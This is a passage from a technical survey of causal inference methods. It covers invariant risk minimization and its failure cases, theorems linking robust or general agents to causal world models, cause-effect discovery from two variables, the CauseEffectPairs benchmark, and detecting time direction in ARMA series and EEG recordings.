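In the third row, selection by error chooses a predictor that will fail if the measurement later deteriorates, because no training environment showed signs of this. Invariant causal prediction avoids this mistake, but in the first two rows it returns no variables to predict with. Both methods also become slow with many variables, because 20 features have more than a million subsets.

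### Invariant risk minimization

Selecting variables doesn't help with images, because no fixed set of pixels contains the shape of a cow. In 2019 Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), which learns the features instead of choosing them from a list. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, state the objective with a feature map Φ, which turns an input into features, and a final predictor w, which turns the features into an answer:

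minimise Σₑ πₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other final predictor has a lower Rₑ with the same Φ.

Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e and πₑ is that environment's share of the data. Ordinary training minimises the same sum without the constraint. If cows stand on grass in 90% of one environment's photos and 70% of another's, the best weight for a "grass" feature differs between them. No single w is then optimal in both, so the constraint should exclude the feature.

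The constraint contains a separate minimisation for each environment, which makes it hard to enforce. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced w with a single number that multiplies the output of Φ, and fixed it at 1. If 1 is the best multiplier in environment e, the slope of Rₑ with respect to w is zero at w = 1. They add a penalty proportional to the square of this slope to the training loss.

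Ahuja and colleagues compared IRM with ordinary training. Under covariate shift, both approach the same solution as the data grow, and neither clearly needs fewer examples. If some features are effects of the target or share a hidden cause with it, ordinary training can keep using them even with unlimited data. They proved that IRM gets close to the invariant predictor for linear and polynomial models of this kind. But the guarantee assumes on the order of nᵖ training environments, where n is the dimension of the data and p is the degree of the polynomial.

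With too few environments, IRM can do worse than ordinary training. In the worked example, let X₂ = cY + M, with c = 1 in one training environment and c = 0.5 in the other, and let 80% of the data come from the first. The causal predictor X₁ has a slope of zero in both environments, but so does X₂ − 0.5X₁. IRM selects X₂ − 0.5X₁ because its average training error is 0.7, compared with 1 for the causal predictor. In a new environment with c = −1, its error is 10.5, while ordinary regression on the pooled data has an error of about 5.6. A third training environment with another value of c would have ruled out this solution.

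Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that this is a general problem. They studied a classification model in which some hidden features relate to the label in the same way in every environment and others, the unstable features, do not. With linear feature maps, if there are no more training environments than unstable features, a predictor that uses only the unstable features can satisfy the constraint and have a lower training error than the best invariant predictor.

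Their result for nonlinear feature maps is more damaging, because neural networks are nonlinear. They built a feature map that behaves like the invariant one on nearly all the training data, so the penalty is close to zero. On data far enough from the training environments, it behaves like the result of ordinary training. A small penalty therefore does not show that a network has found invariant features, and IRM can fail under the large shifts it was designed for. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) traced other failures to the single-number version of w, which can accept predictors that the full constraint excludes.

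These proofs show that IRM can fail, but they don't show how often it does, or how well IRM and causal predictors in general perform on real data.

### From robust behaviour back to a causal model

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must know if it does well under many shifts. Their agent observes some variables, makes one decision, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. An image classifier is one such agent, where the decision is its guess and a lower loss means a higher utility. In the simplest version, the agent is told which shift has occurred but cannot retrain. Its *regret* is the gap between its expected utility and that of the best possible decision rule for the shifted environment.

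Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has zero regret under every shift in a large class, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that affect the utility, directly or indirectly. These include variables that the agent never observes. If the regret is at most δ, the decisions determine an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can work out low-regret decisions.

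The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its mind. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, give an example with two variables, A and B, each 0 or 1. The agent earns 1 if its decision equals A and nothing otherwise. An observer who knows this rule, but not how A and B are related, can proceed as follows:

1. Tell the agent that B has been set to 0. It decides 0, so A = 0 must be the likelier value.
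2. Find an intervention that reverses the decision. Setting A to 1 does so.
3. Tell the agent that the first intervention happens with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. Vary q and note where the decision switches. Here it switches at q = 5/7.
4. At that point both decisions are equally good, so A = 0 has probability 0.5. It can only come from the first intervention, so q × P(A = 0 | do(B = 0)) = 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.7.
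5. Repeat with B set to 1. This time P(A = 0) is 0.1. Setting B changes A, so B causes A.

With more variables, the observer starts from those that directly affect the utility and works backwards through their causes.

If the agent's regret (its loss in expected utility) can be as high as 0.1, its decision could switch anywhere between q = 0.64 and q = 0.79. The observer can then conclude only that the probability in step 4 lies between about 0.64 and 0.78. With this much uncertainty, the observer could miss a weak effect of B on A, which is why the approximate model may lack some weak causal links.

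The class of shifts is very large. It consists of *local interventions*, which change a variable's value by a fixed rule that does not depend on any other variable, and random mixtures of these. Examples are setting a variable to a constant, moving an object in an image or adding noise. The agent must handle these shifts for every variable in the environment, as well as the loss of some of its inputs. The class excludes selective sampling, as with the broken weather stations.

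The theorem also requires that each variable has finitely many values, that no single decision rule is best under every distribution, and that the agent's decision does not affect the environment in ways that matter for the utility. Even then, the result holds only for "almost all" environments. In one exception, a variable affects only the spread of another and never the expected utility, so the agent can ignore the first variable.

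One consequence is a limit on what training can guarantee. Suppose a model must predict a city's altitude from its temperature and keep its regret low under any known intervention on either variable. The model has to encode that altitude causes temperature, because heating a city and raising it require different adjustments to the prediction. Observations from a single country do not reveal this causal direction, so no training method can guarantee low regret from them alone. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the learning problem.

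A predictor can minimise worst-case error and still have high regret. In the worked example, someone who knows that Var(M) = v should give X₂ a weight of 1/(1 + v), for an error of v/(1 + v). The causal predictor minimises worst-case error by ignoring X₂, but at v = 0.25 its error is 0.8 higher than this, so its regret is high. A low-regret agent has to know how X₂ depends on Y and how much weight to give X₂ after each change.

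The theorem also does not allow anyone to infer causal knowledge from a few successful tests. In the example, the two-feature predictor keeps its error of 0.2 under any change in the variance of X₁, and it beats the causal predictor when the variance of M increases fivefold. Where the theorem applies, it concerns answers to interventions, one of the three senses of having captured causal structure. It shows that an observer could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's behaviour, but the network need not contain separate parts for separate mechanisms.

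### Agents that act and agents with new goals

In *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents*, Ceriscioli (2026) objects that the 2024 theorem applies to very few tasks, because the decisions of real systems usually affect their environment. A sprinkler controller, for example, earns its reward by making the lawn wet. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove a version of the theorem for tasks like this. The algorithm in their earlier workshop paper still needs the agent's optimal decisions under all mixtures of local interventions, and it also requires the observer to know in advance how the decision affects the variables next to it in the graph.

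Other theorems replace new environments with new goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study an agent that sees the full state of a fixed environment and can pursue sequences of up to n sub-goals. Its success rate on each is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that its choices reveal the probability P of each transition from one state to another under a given action, with an error of at most

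√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches its choice. The observer asks the agent to choose between two goals: trying an action n times with at most k successes, or with more than k. If the action succeeds 30% of the time and n is 100, a good agent switches when k is about 30. For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.11. If the agent cares only about the immediate next state, its choices may contain no information about these probabilities.

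The guarantee requires competence at every goal the proof uses, which real agents are unlikely to have. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a result that needs low regret only on average over the goals and also covers agents that choose at random between actions.

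An agent's success at new goals is weaker evidence of causal knowledge than its success under new shifts. Suppose the state has two variables, X and Y, and X affects Y within one time step. An agent can plan perfectly for any goal if it knows how each action changes the pair. Richens and colleagues show that this knowledge almost never determines whether X causes Y or Y causes X. The agent could therefore succeed at every goal in its own environment and still respond wrongly if someone intervened on Y.

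Nayebi also proves that the transition probabilities do not in general determine counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on the same occasion. Suppose two actions each succeed half the time. They might always succeed on the same occasions, or one might succeed exactly when the other fails. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so even perfect performance on the goals in the theorem would not show which case the agent is in.

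## Telling cause from effect in two variables

The observer in Richens and Everitt's proof could intervene on any variable, and Guo and colleagues simulated thousands of environments. But a researcher often has only one table with two columns, such as the altitudes and temperatures of weather stations. Any method that infers the causal direction from such a table must assume something about the mechanism. Most methods also assume no hidden common cause, no feedback between the variables, and no selective sampling, which leaves only the possibilities that X causes Y or Y causes X.

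### Testing the residuals

An additive noise model has the form Y = f(X) + N, where the noise N is independent of X. For the weather stations, this means that temperatures scatter around their typical value in the same way at every altitude. Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues (2008), in *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models*, proposed the following test:

1. Fit a curve that predicts Y from X.
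2. Subtract the predictions from the actual values of Y to get the residuals.
3. Test whether the residuals are independent of X.
4. Do the same with X and Y exchanged.
5. If the residuals are independent of the predictor in only one direction, infer that this predictor is the cause.

If the residuals are independent of the input variable in both directions, the data do not determine which variable is the cause. If they are independent in neither direction, no additive noise model fits.

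The residuals are independent of the predictor only if their whole distribution is the same at every value of the predictor. Zero correlation is a weaker condition that only rules out a linear trend. Least-squares fitting removes that trend whichever variable is used as the predictor, so testing for correlation cannot show which variable is the cause.

Two dice show the difference. Let X be the roll of the first die and Y the total of both, so that X causes Y and the second die is the noise. Whatever X is, the total minus X is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6. In the other direction, the best prediction of X is half the total:

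| Total Y | Possible values of X | Residual X − Y/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 to 3 | −1 to 1 |
| 7 | 1 to 6 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| 12 | 6 | 0 |

The average residual is zero at every total, so the residuals are uncorrelated with Y. But their spread depends on Y, so an independence test with enough data will reject this direction.

With real data the fitted curve is never exact, and its errors make the residuals depend slightly on the predictor even in the right direction. Nobody knows in general how much dependence to allow for this. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, therefore compare the two directions and choose the one with less dependence. They prove that a version of this procedure finds the right answer as the data grow, provided that an additive noise model holds in the causal direction but not in the reverse.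 The procedure gives an answer even when neither model fits.

### When the direction is identifiable

The dice are an example of a linear relation with non-Gaussian noise. *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* (Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues, 2006) showed that the data determine the complete causal graph for linear systems of this kind if there are no hidden common causes.

If the cause and the noise are both Gaussian and the relation is linear, observational data can't show which variable is the cause. Suppose Y = X + N, where X and N are independent and have variance 1. Then X = 0.5Y + M, where M is Gaussian with variance 0.5 and independent of Y. The two equations generate the same joint distribution. The direction still matters for interventions, because raising X raises Y only if X is the cause.

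Hoyer and colleagues proved that nonlinearity usually makes the causal direction identifiable. For a fixed function f and noise distribution, with all densities smooth and positive, a backward additive noise model can exist only if the logarithm of the cause's density solves a differential equation determined by f and the noise. The solutions have at most three free parameters, whereas the space of possible log-densities is infinite-dimensional. A backward model therefore requires the distribution of the cause to match the mechanism, which should be rare under the ICM principle. If the cause and the noise are both Gaussian, a backward model can exist only if f is linear.

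Another exception occurs when the cause and the noise both have a Gumbel distribution, a skewed distribution common in the study of extreme events. The linear relation Y = −X + N then also has a backward model, with a curved function. Shimizu and colleagues' result still holds because it covers only linear models in either direction.

Hoyer and colleagues also tried the test on recorded data. Each p-value below is the probability of seeing at least as much dependence if the residuals were independent of the predictor.

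| Data | p-value, accepted direction | p-value, reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Old Faithful geyser: length of eruption → wait until the next | 0.5 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Abalone (shellfish): age → shell length | 0.19 | below 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 349 German weather stations: altitude → temperature | 0.017 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The reverse direction fits far worse in every row. But the forward p-value for altitude and temperature, 0.017, is below the 2% threshold that Hoyer and colleagues used in their simulations, so the additive noise model is only an approximation for that pair.

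They also paired each waiting time at the geyser with the length of the next eruption. Both directions failed, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵ for "wait causes next eruption" and 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ for the reverse. A procedure that chose the direction with the higher p-value would have identified the eruption as the cause of the wait before it.

### Relations without noise

Residuals are no help if Y = f(X) exactly and f is invertible, because then both regressions fit perfectly. *Information-geometric causal inference*, which Daniušis and colleagues introduced in 2010, compares the slope of f with the density of X instead. In the simplest case both variables range from 0 to 1 and f is increasing. The method computes

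C = ∫₀¹ log f′(x) p(x) dx

and infers that X causes Y if C is negative, and that Y causes X if C is positive. Exchanging the variables gives −C.

The argument for this rule assumes that log f′ is uncorrelated with the density p(x). C, which is the average of log f′(x) weighted by p(x), then equals the unweighted average over the interval. The average slope is 1, because f rises by 1 over an interval of length 1. An average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average, so C is at most log 1 = 0, and it is zero only if f is a straight line.

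Take y = x² with x uniform on [0, 1]. The slope is 2x, so

C = ∫₀¹ log(2x) dx = log 2 − 1 ≈ −0.31,

and the method correctly infers that x is the cause. In the other direction the function is the square root. A tenth of all the y-values lie between 0 and 0.01, where the square root rises ten times as steeply as it does on average. The density of y is therefore high where the inverse function is steep, and the integral is +0.31.

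If the density of x is 2x instead of uniform, it equals the slope, so y is uniform and C = log 2 − 0.5 ≈ +0.19. The method then picks the wrong direction. The efficient neuron is an example of this, because its response curve fits the stimuli it encounters.

C also equals the entropy of Y minus the entropy of X, so the method in effect selects the more evenly spread variable as the cause. This comparison depends on a reference distribution. Researchers usually rescale both variables to run from 0 to 1, which corresponds to a uniform reference, or to have variance 1, which corresponds to a Gaussian one. Mooij and colleagues have no general rule for choosing between them.

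### Comparing prediction errors

A simpler method fits a regression in each direction and infers that the direction with the smaller mean squared error is the causal one. The variables need a common scale, since an error in degrees cannot be compared with one in metres. Blöbaum, Janzing and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of cause-effect inference by comparing regression errors*, rescale both to run from 0 to 1 and prove that the rule works in the limit of small noise, under these assumptions:

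- The average effect φ(c) is a smooth, strictly increasing function of the cause c, and its inverse is never infinitely steep.
- Both variables are bounded and have no common cause.
- Across the range of c, the slope φ′(c) is uncorrelated with the product of the noise variance at c and the density of c.

The noise may depend on the cause, unlike in an additive noise model. As the noise shrinks, the ratio of the error in predicting the cause to the error in predicting the effect approaches the average of 1/φ′(c)², weighted by that same product. Under the third assumption, this average is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when φ is a straight line.

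When there is little noise, the scatter plot of effect against cause is a thick curve. Where the curve has slope s, a vertical width of w corresponds to a horizontal width of w/s, so the cause is hard to predict where the curve is flat. For φ(c) = (c + c²)/2, the slope rises from 0.5 at c = 0 to 1.5 at c = 1. If c is uniform on this interval and the noise is equally large everywhere, the average of 1/φ′(c)² is 4/3, so the squared error is a third larger when predicting the cause from the effect than when predicting the effect from the cause. But if the density of c were proportional to the square of the slope, the ratio of these errors would be about 0.92, and the rule of choosing the direction with the smaller error would give the wrong answer.

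Blöbaum and colleagues simulated data in which the noise depended strongly on the cause and the function could not be inverted. The additive noise method did worse than guessing on these data because it assumes that the noise is independent of the cause. Error comparison did well because several values of the cause can produce the same effect, and no regression can recover which one did.

Blöbaum and colleagues' results on real data are harder to explain. The simple regression function ax² + c worked best, though they think it is unlikely to match the true relations. Stienstra (2026), in *One Ruler*, found that flexible regression functions fit both directions equally well, and the method then did no better than chance. The theorem is about the best possible predictions in each direction, which flexible functions should approximate better, so it probably doesn't explain why simple functions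 succeed. Blöbaum and colleagues suggest that the relation from cause to effect may tend to be simpler than its reverse, but they leave this open.

### The CauseEffectPairs benchmark

To test such methods, Mooij and colleagues collected 100 pairs of variables from 37 data sets in fields such as meteorology, medicine and economics. They chose pairs whose causal direction seemed clear from what the variables mean, and wrote a justification for each. They did not run experiments to confirm the directions.

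For altitude and temperature, Mooij and colleagues also considered latitude as a possible common cause, because Germany's mountains are in the south. But this would tend to make high places warmer, and the higher stations are colder, so the direct effect must dominate. Readers have to take the causal direction of other pairs more on trust. For example, the latitude of a country's capital is labeled as a cause of life expectancy, and the stock returns of Hang Seng Bank as a cause of those of HSBC. Mooij and colleagues accept that common causes and selection may produce part of the dependence in their pairs.

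Many pairs are near-duplicates. Seven of them relate the age of abalone to different measures of size. Mooij and colleagues therefore gave each data set a total weight of 1, which makes the benchmark equivalent to about 37 independent pairs. They tested the methods on the 95 pairs in which both variables are single numbers, with these results:

- The original additive noise method got 63 ± 10% of the weighted pairs right. A version that compares entropies got 69 ± 10%.
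- Additive noise methods that assume Gaussian distributions were hardly better than chance.
- Information-geometric methods ranged from below chance to clearly above it, depending on how they estimated entropy and which reference distribution they used. Earlier work on fewer pairs had reported about 80%.

None of these accuracies is statistically significant after correction for the number of attempts. Someone who guesses on 37 independent pairs gets at least 24 right, or 65%, about one time in twenty. Mooij and colleagues compared 37 methods, so about two of them should reach 65% by luck. They estimate that such an accuracy would be significant only with about 120 weighted pairs.

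Some methods were also very sensitive to small changes in the data. Mooij and colleagues rescaled each variable to a standard deviation of 1, then added noise with a standard deviation of one billionth. The accuracy of the original information-geometric methods with the uniform reference dropped to chance level. These methods use the logarithms of gaps between neighbouring values. Rounding makes many recorded values identical, and the noise separates them by about a billionth, which has a logarithm near −21. The additive noise methods based on independence tests remained stable.

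One of the best information-geometric methods used only the standard deviation of each variable divided by its range, and picked the variable with the larger ratio as the cause. This rule doesn't use the relationship between the two variables, so shuffling one column, which destroys all dependence between them, wouldn't change the result. Its success suggests that causes and effects in this collection differ in the shape of their distributions, perhaps only because of which variables people record and how. Rounding may be a similar clue, since *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) notes that causes in the benchmark are more often discrete than effects.

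### Later results

The benchmark has since grown to 108 pairs, and Brogueira and Figueiredo describe it as the only widely accepted one with real data. Accuracies from different papers are hard to compare because researchers leave out different pairs and weight the rest differently. Stienstra therefore ran several methods under one set of rules, requiring each method to decide on every pair. *FoundCause* (2026) reports a similar comparison that includes a new neural network pretrained to infer causal graphs from tables of data.

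| Method | Weighted accuracy, Stienstra | Weighted accuracy, *FoundCause* |
|---|---|---|
| SLOPE (shortest description by regression) | 77.2% | – |
| File compression | 74.7% | – |
| Regression-error comparison | 70.7% | 63.7% |
| Information-geometric, uniform reference | 66.1% | – |
| Information-geometric, Gaussian reference | 54.5% | – |
| SLOPPY (another specialised two-variable method) | – | 69.8% |
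| *FoundCause* network | – | 68.4% |
| Linear non-Gaussian model | – | 49.8% |

Both comparisons used 102 pairs, except that SLOPE ran on 100. The two results for regression-error comparison differ by seven points, as much as many of the methods differ from each other. Without weights, the *FoundCause* network had the highest accuracy in its comparison, 76.5%. Its weighted score was lower because it did best on data sets that contribute many similar pairs. Implementation can change accuracy considerably even within one method. Two versions of the likelihood-ratio test in *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) got 54.1% and 66.3% on 98 pairs.

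SLOPE has a published accuracy of 82.4%, but Stienstra traced this to a rule for skipping the pairs where its confidence was lowest. The accuracy originally reported for regression-error comparison was for the function class that did best on the benchmark. It falls to about 63–65% when the class is fixed in advance.

Stienstra's own compression method rounds both variables to 256 levels, sorts the values of Y by X, and compresses the differences between successive values with an ordinary file compressor. It then does the same with X sorted by Y. If Y is a smooth function of X plus noise, the first list should compress better than the second, relative to how well each variable compresses unsorted. The 95% confidence interval for the method's accuracy on the benchmark is 63% to 85%, which is too wide to distinguish it from most of the other methods.

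The method also failed a test that Stienstra had set in advance. For noiseless, invertible functions, it should have had no usable signal and scored about 50%, but it scored 27.6%. Part of its signal must come from how rounding interacts with the function's curvature.

Methods that do well on real pairs can do poorly on simulated ones, and vice versa. SLOPE scored between 45% and 47% on three sets of simulated pairs created by Mooij and colleagues. In Blöbaum and colleagues' experiments, the additive noise method was generally the best on those sets but did worse than SLOPE and regression-error comparison on the real pairs.

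A hidden common cause is also a problem, because these methods output a direction even when neither variable affects the other. Stienstra simulated 500 such pairs. SLOPE's confidence score was no lower on them than on pairs with a real causal link, so the score would not have alerted a user to the problem.

Neural networks can also learn the task from examples. Ton, Sejdinovic and Fukumizu (2021), in *Meta Learning for Causal Direction*, describe classifiers trained on up to 10,000 synthetic pairs with known directions. Their own method trains a single network on many data sets to generate effects from causes, and adapts it to each new data set. Networks trained in these ways can learn any regularity that separates causes from effects in the examples, including artifacts of how the examples were produced.

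### How simulations reveal the direction by accident

Simulated data have known causal directions, but the simulation can leave clues to those directions in the data. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found that variance tends to increase from cause to effect in standard simulations of linear systems, because each variable combines variation from its causes with noise of its own.

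Suppose B = A + N, where A and N are independent and each has variance 1, so B has variance 2. Some methods score a direction by adding the variance of the supposed cause to the error of predicting the effect, then choose the direction with the lower score. A → B scores 1 + 1 = 2 and B → A scores 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so they choose correctly. If A is recorded in units a tenth the size, its variance becomes 100. The scores become 101 and 52, and the methods choose B → A. With real weather station data, the inferred direction could depend on whether altitude is in metres or kilometres.

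Reisach and colleagues measured how often variance increases along the causal paths in a graph, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that variance carries no information about direction. The average was above 0.94 in their simulated linear systems. They then built a deliberately naive method that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. It matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two prominent methods that search for causal graphs by gradient descent. After they rescaled every variable to variance 1, the naive method did no better than a random ordering, and NOTEARS also did far worse than before. In real protein data the measure was 0.57, close to uninformative.

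Rescaled data can still contain clues to causal order. In a chain where each variable equals the previous one plus noise of variance 1, the variances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlations between neighbours are 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87, and rescaling does not change them. A rule based on correlations rising along the chain can therefore beat chance on rescaled data. Two variables have only one correlation, so this clue is absent. *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* (2026) rescales cause and effect by default to avoid bias from their scales.

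### From the data to a trained network

All these methods fit models, some of them neural networks, but their conclusions are about the data. A network that predicts the first die from the total can do no better than output half the total, and its residuals will still depend on the total. This dependence shows that no additive noise model runs from the total to the die. If a network instead predicts the total from the die, which is the causal direction, dependent residuals could equally mean that the network fits poorly.

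Residuals also cannot distinguish between networks that make the same predictions. On Khanzadeh and colleagues' digit images, a network that followed the shape rule and one that followed the hue rule would have identical errors, so any residual test would give the same result for both. Learning speed, another proposed criterion, does depend on the network and its training as well as on the data. Asking a language model whether altitude causes temperature is a different kind of test, because the model can answer from what people have written about the two words, without any measurements.

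## Telling forward from backward in a time series

The directions in the CauseEffectPairs benchmark rest on people's judgement of what the variables mean. The direction of time is easier to be sure of, because almost every recorded series comes with its true order. Researchers can therefore reverse a recording, hide which version is which, and see whether a method picks the original. Since causes come before their effects, this tests whether independent residuals mark the causal direction. Bauer, Schölkopf and Peters (2016), in *The Arrow of Time in Multivariate Time Series*, call the question of time direction mainly academic, since people rarely lose track of the order of their data.

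### Autoregressive models and their reversal

An *autoregressive moving average* (ARMA) process builds each value from earlier values, earlier noise terms and one new noise term:

X(t) = φ₁X(t−1) + … + φₚX(t−p) + ε(t) + θ₁ε(t−1) + … + θ_qε(t−q).

The terms with φ are the autoregressive part, and the terms with θ are the moving average part. The noise terms ε(t) are independent and identically distributed with mean zero. Statisticians call the process "causal" if ε(t) is also independent of every earlier value of the series. Here "causal" refers only to the order of time, not to interventions.

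A series can be time-reversible in two senses. It is *reversible in form* if a model of the same kind also describes it when read backwards, with noise independent of all later values. It is *reversible in distribution* if every sequence of values is as probable as the same sequence in reverse. In *Detecting the Direction of Causal Time Series*, Peters, Janzing and colleagues (2009) proved that a causal ARMA process with a non-zero autoregressive part is reversible in form if and only if its noise is Gaussian.

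The Gaussian half of the proof uses the fact that means and covariances determine the whole distribution of a Gaussian process. The covariance of two values depends only on how far apart they are in time. Reversing the series changes neither the means nor the covariances, so the same model fits in both directions.

For the other half, take the simplest case, X(t) = φX(t−1) + ε(t), with φ between −1 and 1 and not zero. Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly gives

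X(t) = ε(t) + φε(t−1) + φ²ε(t−2) + …

Suppose there were also a backward model X(t−1) = ψX(t) + η, with η independent of X(t). Then

η = X(t−1) − ψX(t) = −ψε(t) + (1 − ψφ)[ε(t−1) + φε(t−2) + …].

So X(t) and η are both weighted sums of the same independent noise terms. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, if two such sums are independent, every term with a non-zero weight in both is Gaussian. ε(t−1) has a non-zero weight in both, so if X(t) and η are independent, ε(t−1) is Gaussian, and so are the other noise terms, since they all have the same distribution. Peters and colleagues used a version of the theorem for infinite sums and showed that its extra condition, a bound on the ratios of the weights, holds for every ARMA process of this kind.

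The theorem does not hold without the autoregressive part. For example, the moving average X(t) = ε(t) + ε(t−1) has the same form in both time directions, whatever the noise distribution, because each value is the sum of two neighbouring noise terms and either can be treated as the new one.

The formula for η shows that the backward residual mixes many noise terms, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a Gaussian shape. Some researchers therefore take the direction with the less Gaussian residuals as forward. Bauer and colleagues knew of no theorem that states when this heuristic works.

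Janzing (2009), in *On the entropy production of time series with unidirectional linearity*, used a simple physical model to explain why the noise should be independent of the past and not of the future. Particles arrive at a system one at a time, interact with it by a fixed linear rule, and leave. They are independent of one another when they arrive, so the system's state follows an autoregressive process with independent noise. A linear backward model would require the departing particles to be independent too, but the interaction has made them dependent. Particles that bounce off an uneven wall show the same asymmetry.

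Janzing also proved a quantitative version, in which the total dependence among the particles grows at each step by at least the distance between the joint distribution of X(t−1) and X(t) and the nearest distribution that has a linear backward model. He interprets this growth as entropy production. The result is only a lower bound, because the same Gaussian series can come from an interaction that creates dependence or from one that creates none. A series that looks the same forward and backward can therefore come from an irreversible physical process.

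### A series that is easier to predict backwards

Let X(t) = X(t−1)/2 + e, where e is 0 or 1/2 with equal probability and is independent of the past. Subtracting the means gives an autoregressive process with φ = 1/2 and non-Gaussian noise. In the long run, X is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

In binary, halving a number moves all its digits one place to the right, and e fills the empty first place with a random 0 or 1. Removing that digit and moving the rest one place to the left recovers the previous value, so X(t−1) is 2X(t) if X(t) is below 1/2, and 2X(t) − 1 otherwise.

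| | Predicting X(t) from X(t−1) | Predicting X(t−1) from X(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear prediction | X(t−1)/2 + 1/4 | X(t)/2 + 1/4 |
| Its error variance | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Its residuals | ±1/4 at equal odds, whatever X(t−1) is | An exact function of X(t) |
| Error variance of the best prediction of any form | 1/16 | 0 |

Only the independence of the linear residuals identifies the true direction in this example. Linear models have the same error forward and backward, and flexible models have a smaller error in the wrong direction.

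The residual test must be restricted to linear models. A flexible backward model has residuals of exactly zero, and a constant is independent of everything, so the test would accept both directions. The true direction also depends on what produced the data. The rule "double the number and drop the whole part" is a deterministic system called the doubling map. If a physical device followed this rule, its output would look exactly like the halving series in reverse. The residual test would then choose the wrong direction, while the comparison of flexible models would choose the right one. The theorem does not exclude such cases, because it assumes that the series has an ARMA model in the true direction.

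The advantage of backward prediction also depends on the error measure. If X is recorded to ten binary digits, forward prediction lacks the first digit of the next value and backward prediction lacks the last digit of the previous one, so both lack exactly one bit. But the squared errors differ greatly, because a wrong first digit shifts the number by 1/2 and a wrong last digit shifts it by about 0.001. Language models are scored in bits (or an equivalent unit), so a loss gap between forward and backward models of text cannot arise this way.

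### The algorithm

Peters and colleagues turned the theorem into a procedure for a series whose order is unknown:

1. Fit an ARMA model to the series as given and another to its reversal. The number of terms, up to five of each kind, is chosen by a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters.
2. Compute the residuals of both models.
3. If the residuals look Gaussian, give no answer.
4. In each direction, test whether the residuals are independent of the preceding values. This gives two p-values.
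5. Choose the direction with the higher p-value, but only if exactly one p-value is below a threshold α and the two differ by more than δ. Otherwise give no answer.

With p-values of 0.003 and 0.43, for instance, the procedure would normally choose the second direction, but 0.021 and 0.033 are too close for it to choose. With a smaller α and a larger δ, it gives fewer answers and makes fewer mistakes. As in the test for two variables, the procedure cannot determine the order if the residuals are independent in both directions, and the model does not fit if they are dependent in both.

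In simulations, Peters and colleagues drew noise by raising the absolute value of a Gaussian variable to a power r and keeping its original sign, so that only r = 1 gives Gaussian noise. For each r, they generated 100 series with two autoregressive and two moving-average terms. The procedure found the direction when r was far enough from 1 and failed near 1, as the theorem implies. They also tested purely autoregressive series with one to five terms and five noise distributions. The procedure worked for every distribution except the Gaussian, and best for the Cauchy, which has very heavy tails. With more terms, estimation errors sometimes made the residuals dependent even in the true direction.

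### Results on brain recordings

The main test on real data used an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of electrical activity from the scalp. It had 118 channels from one person, sampled 1,000 times a second. Peters and colleagues cut the first five seconds of each channel into ten pieces, which gave 1,180 series of 500 values each.

At the strictest settings, up to 82% of the procedure's answers were right. Janzing adds that, at that accuracy, the procedure gave an answer for only about 4% of the series. That is roughly 47 answers, about 39 right and 8 wrong, with more than 1,100 series left undecided. At looser settings it gave more answers and made more mistakes, but its accuracy stayed above chance throughout.

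If the 47 answers were independent, guessing would almost never get 39 right. But the recordings all came from one person's brain within five seconds, and neighbouring electrodes pick up many of the same sources, so there may be far fewer than 47 separate pieces of evidence. The 82% is also the best result from many combinations of α and δ.

Peters and colleagues compared their procedure with the linear non-Gaussian method of Shimizu and colleagues, which is designed for independent samples. To apply it, they cut each series into short windows and treated the positions in a window as separate variables. If all the inferred arrows pointed the same way along the window, they took that to be the direction of time.

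| Values per window | Series with an answer | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,100 | 46% |
| 3 | 451 | 66% |
| 4 | 102 | 53% |
| 7 | 242 | 54% |
| 10 | 114 | 46% |

With windows of three values, the method gave about 296 right answers and 155 wrong ones, many more answers than the ARMA procedure gave at its strictest. But no rule sets the window length in advance, and most other lengths did little better than guessing. In Shimizu and colleagues' own trial on 22 series, the method gave 14 answers, 5 of them right.

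The ARMA procedure also beat chance on 200 series from fields such as finance, transport, crime and agriculture. Peters, Janzing and colleagues (2010) tested a trained classifier on the same series, and it beat chance by less. Together these results support the link between independent residuals and the true time order, for the minority of series that a linear model fits clearly better in one direction. For most of the EEG series, the residuals were dependent in both directions, and Peters and colleagues concluded that ARMA models may be too narrow a class.

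### Several series at once

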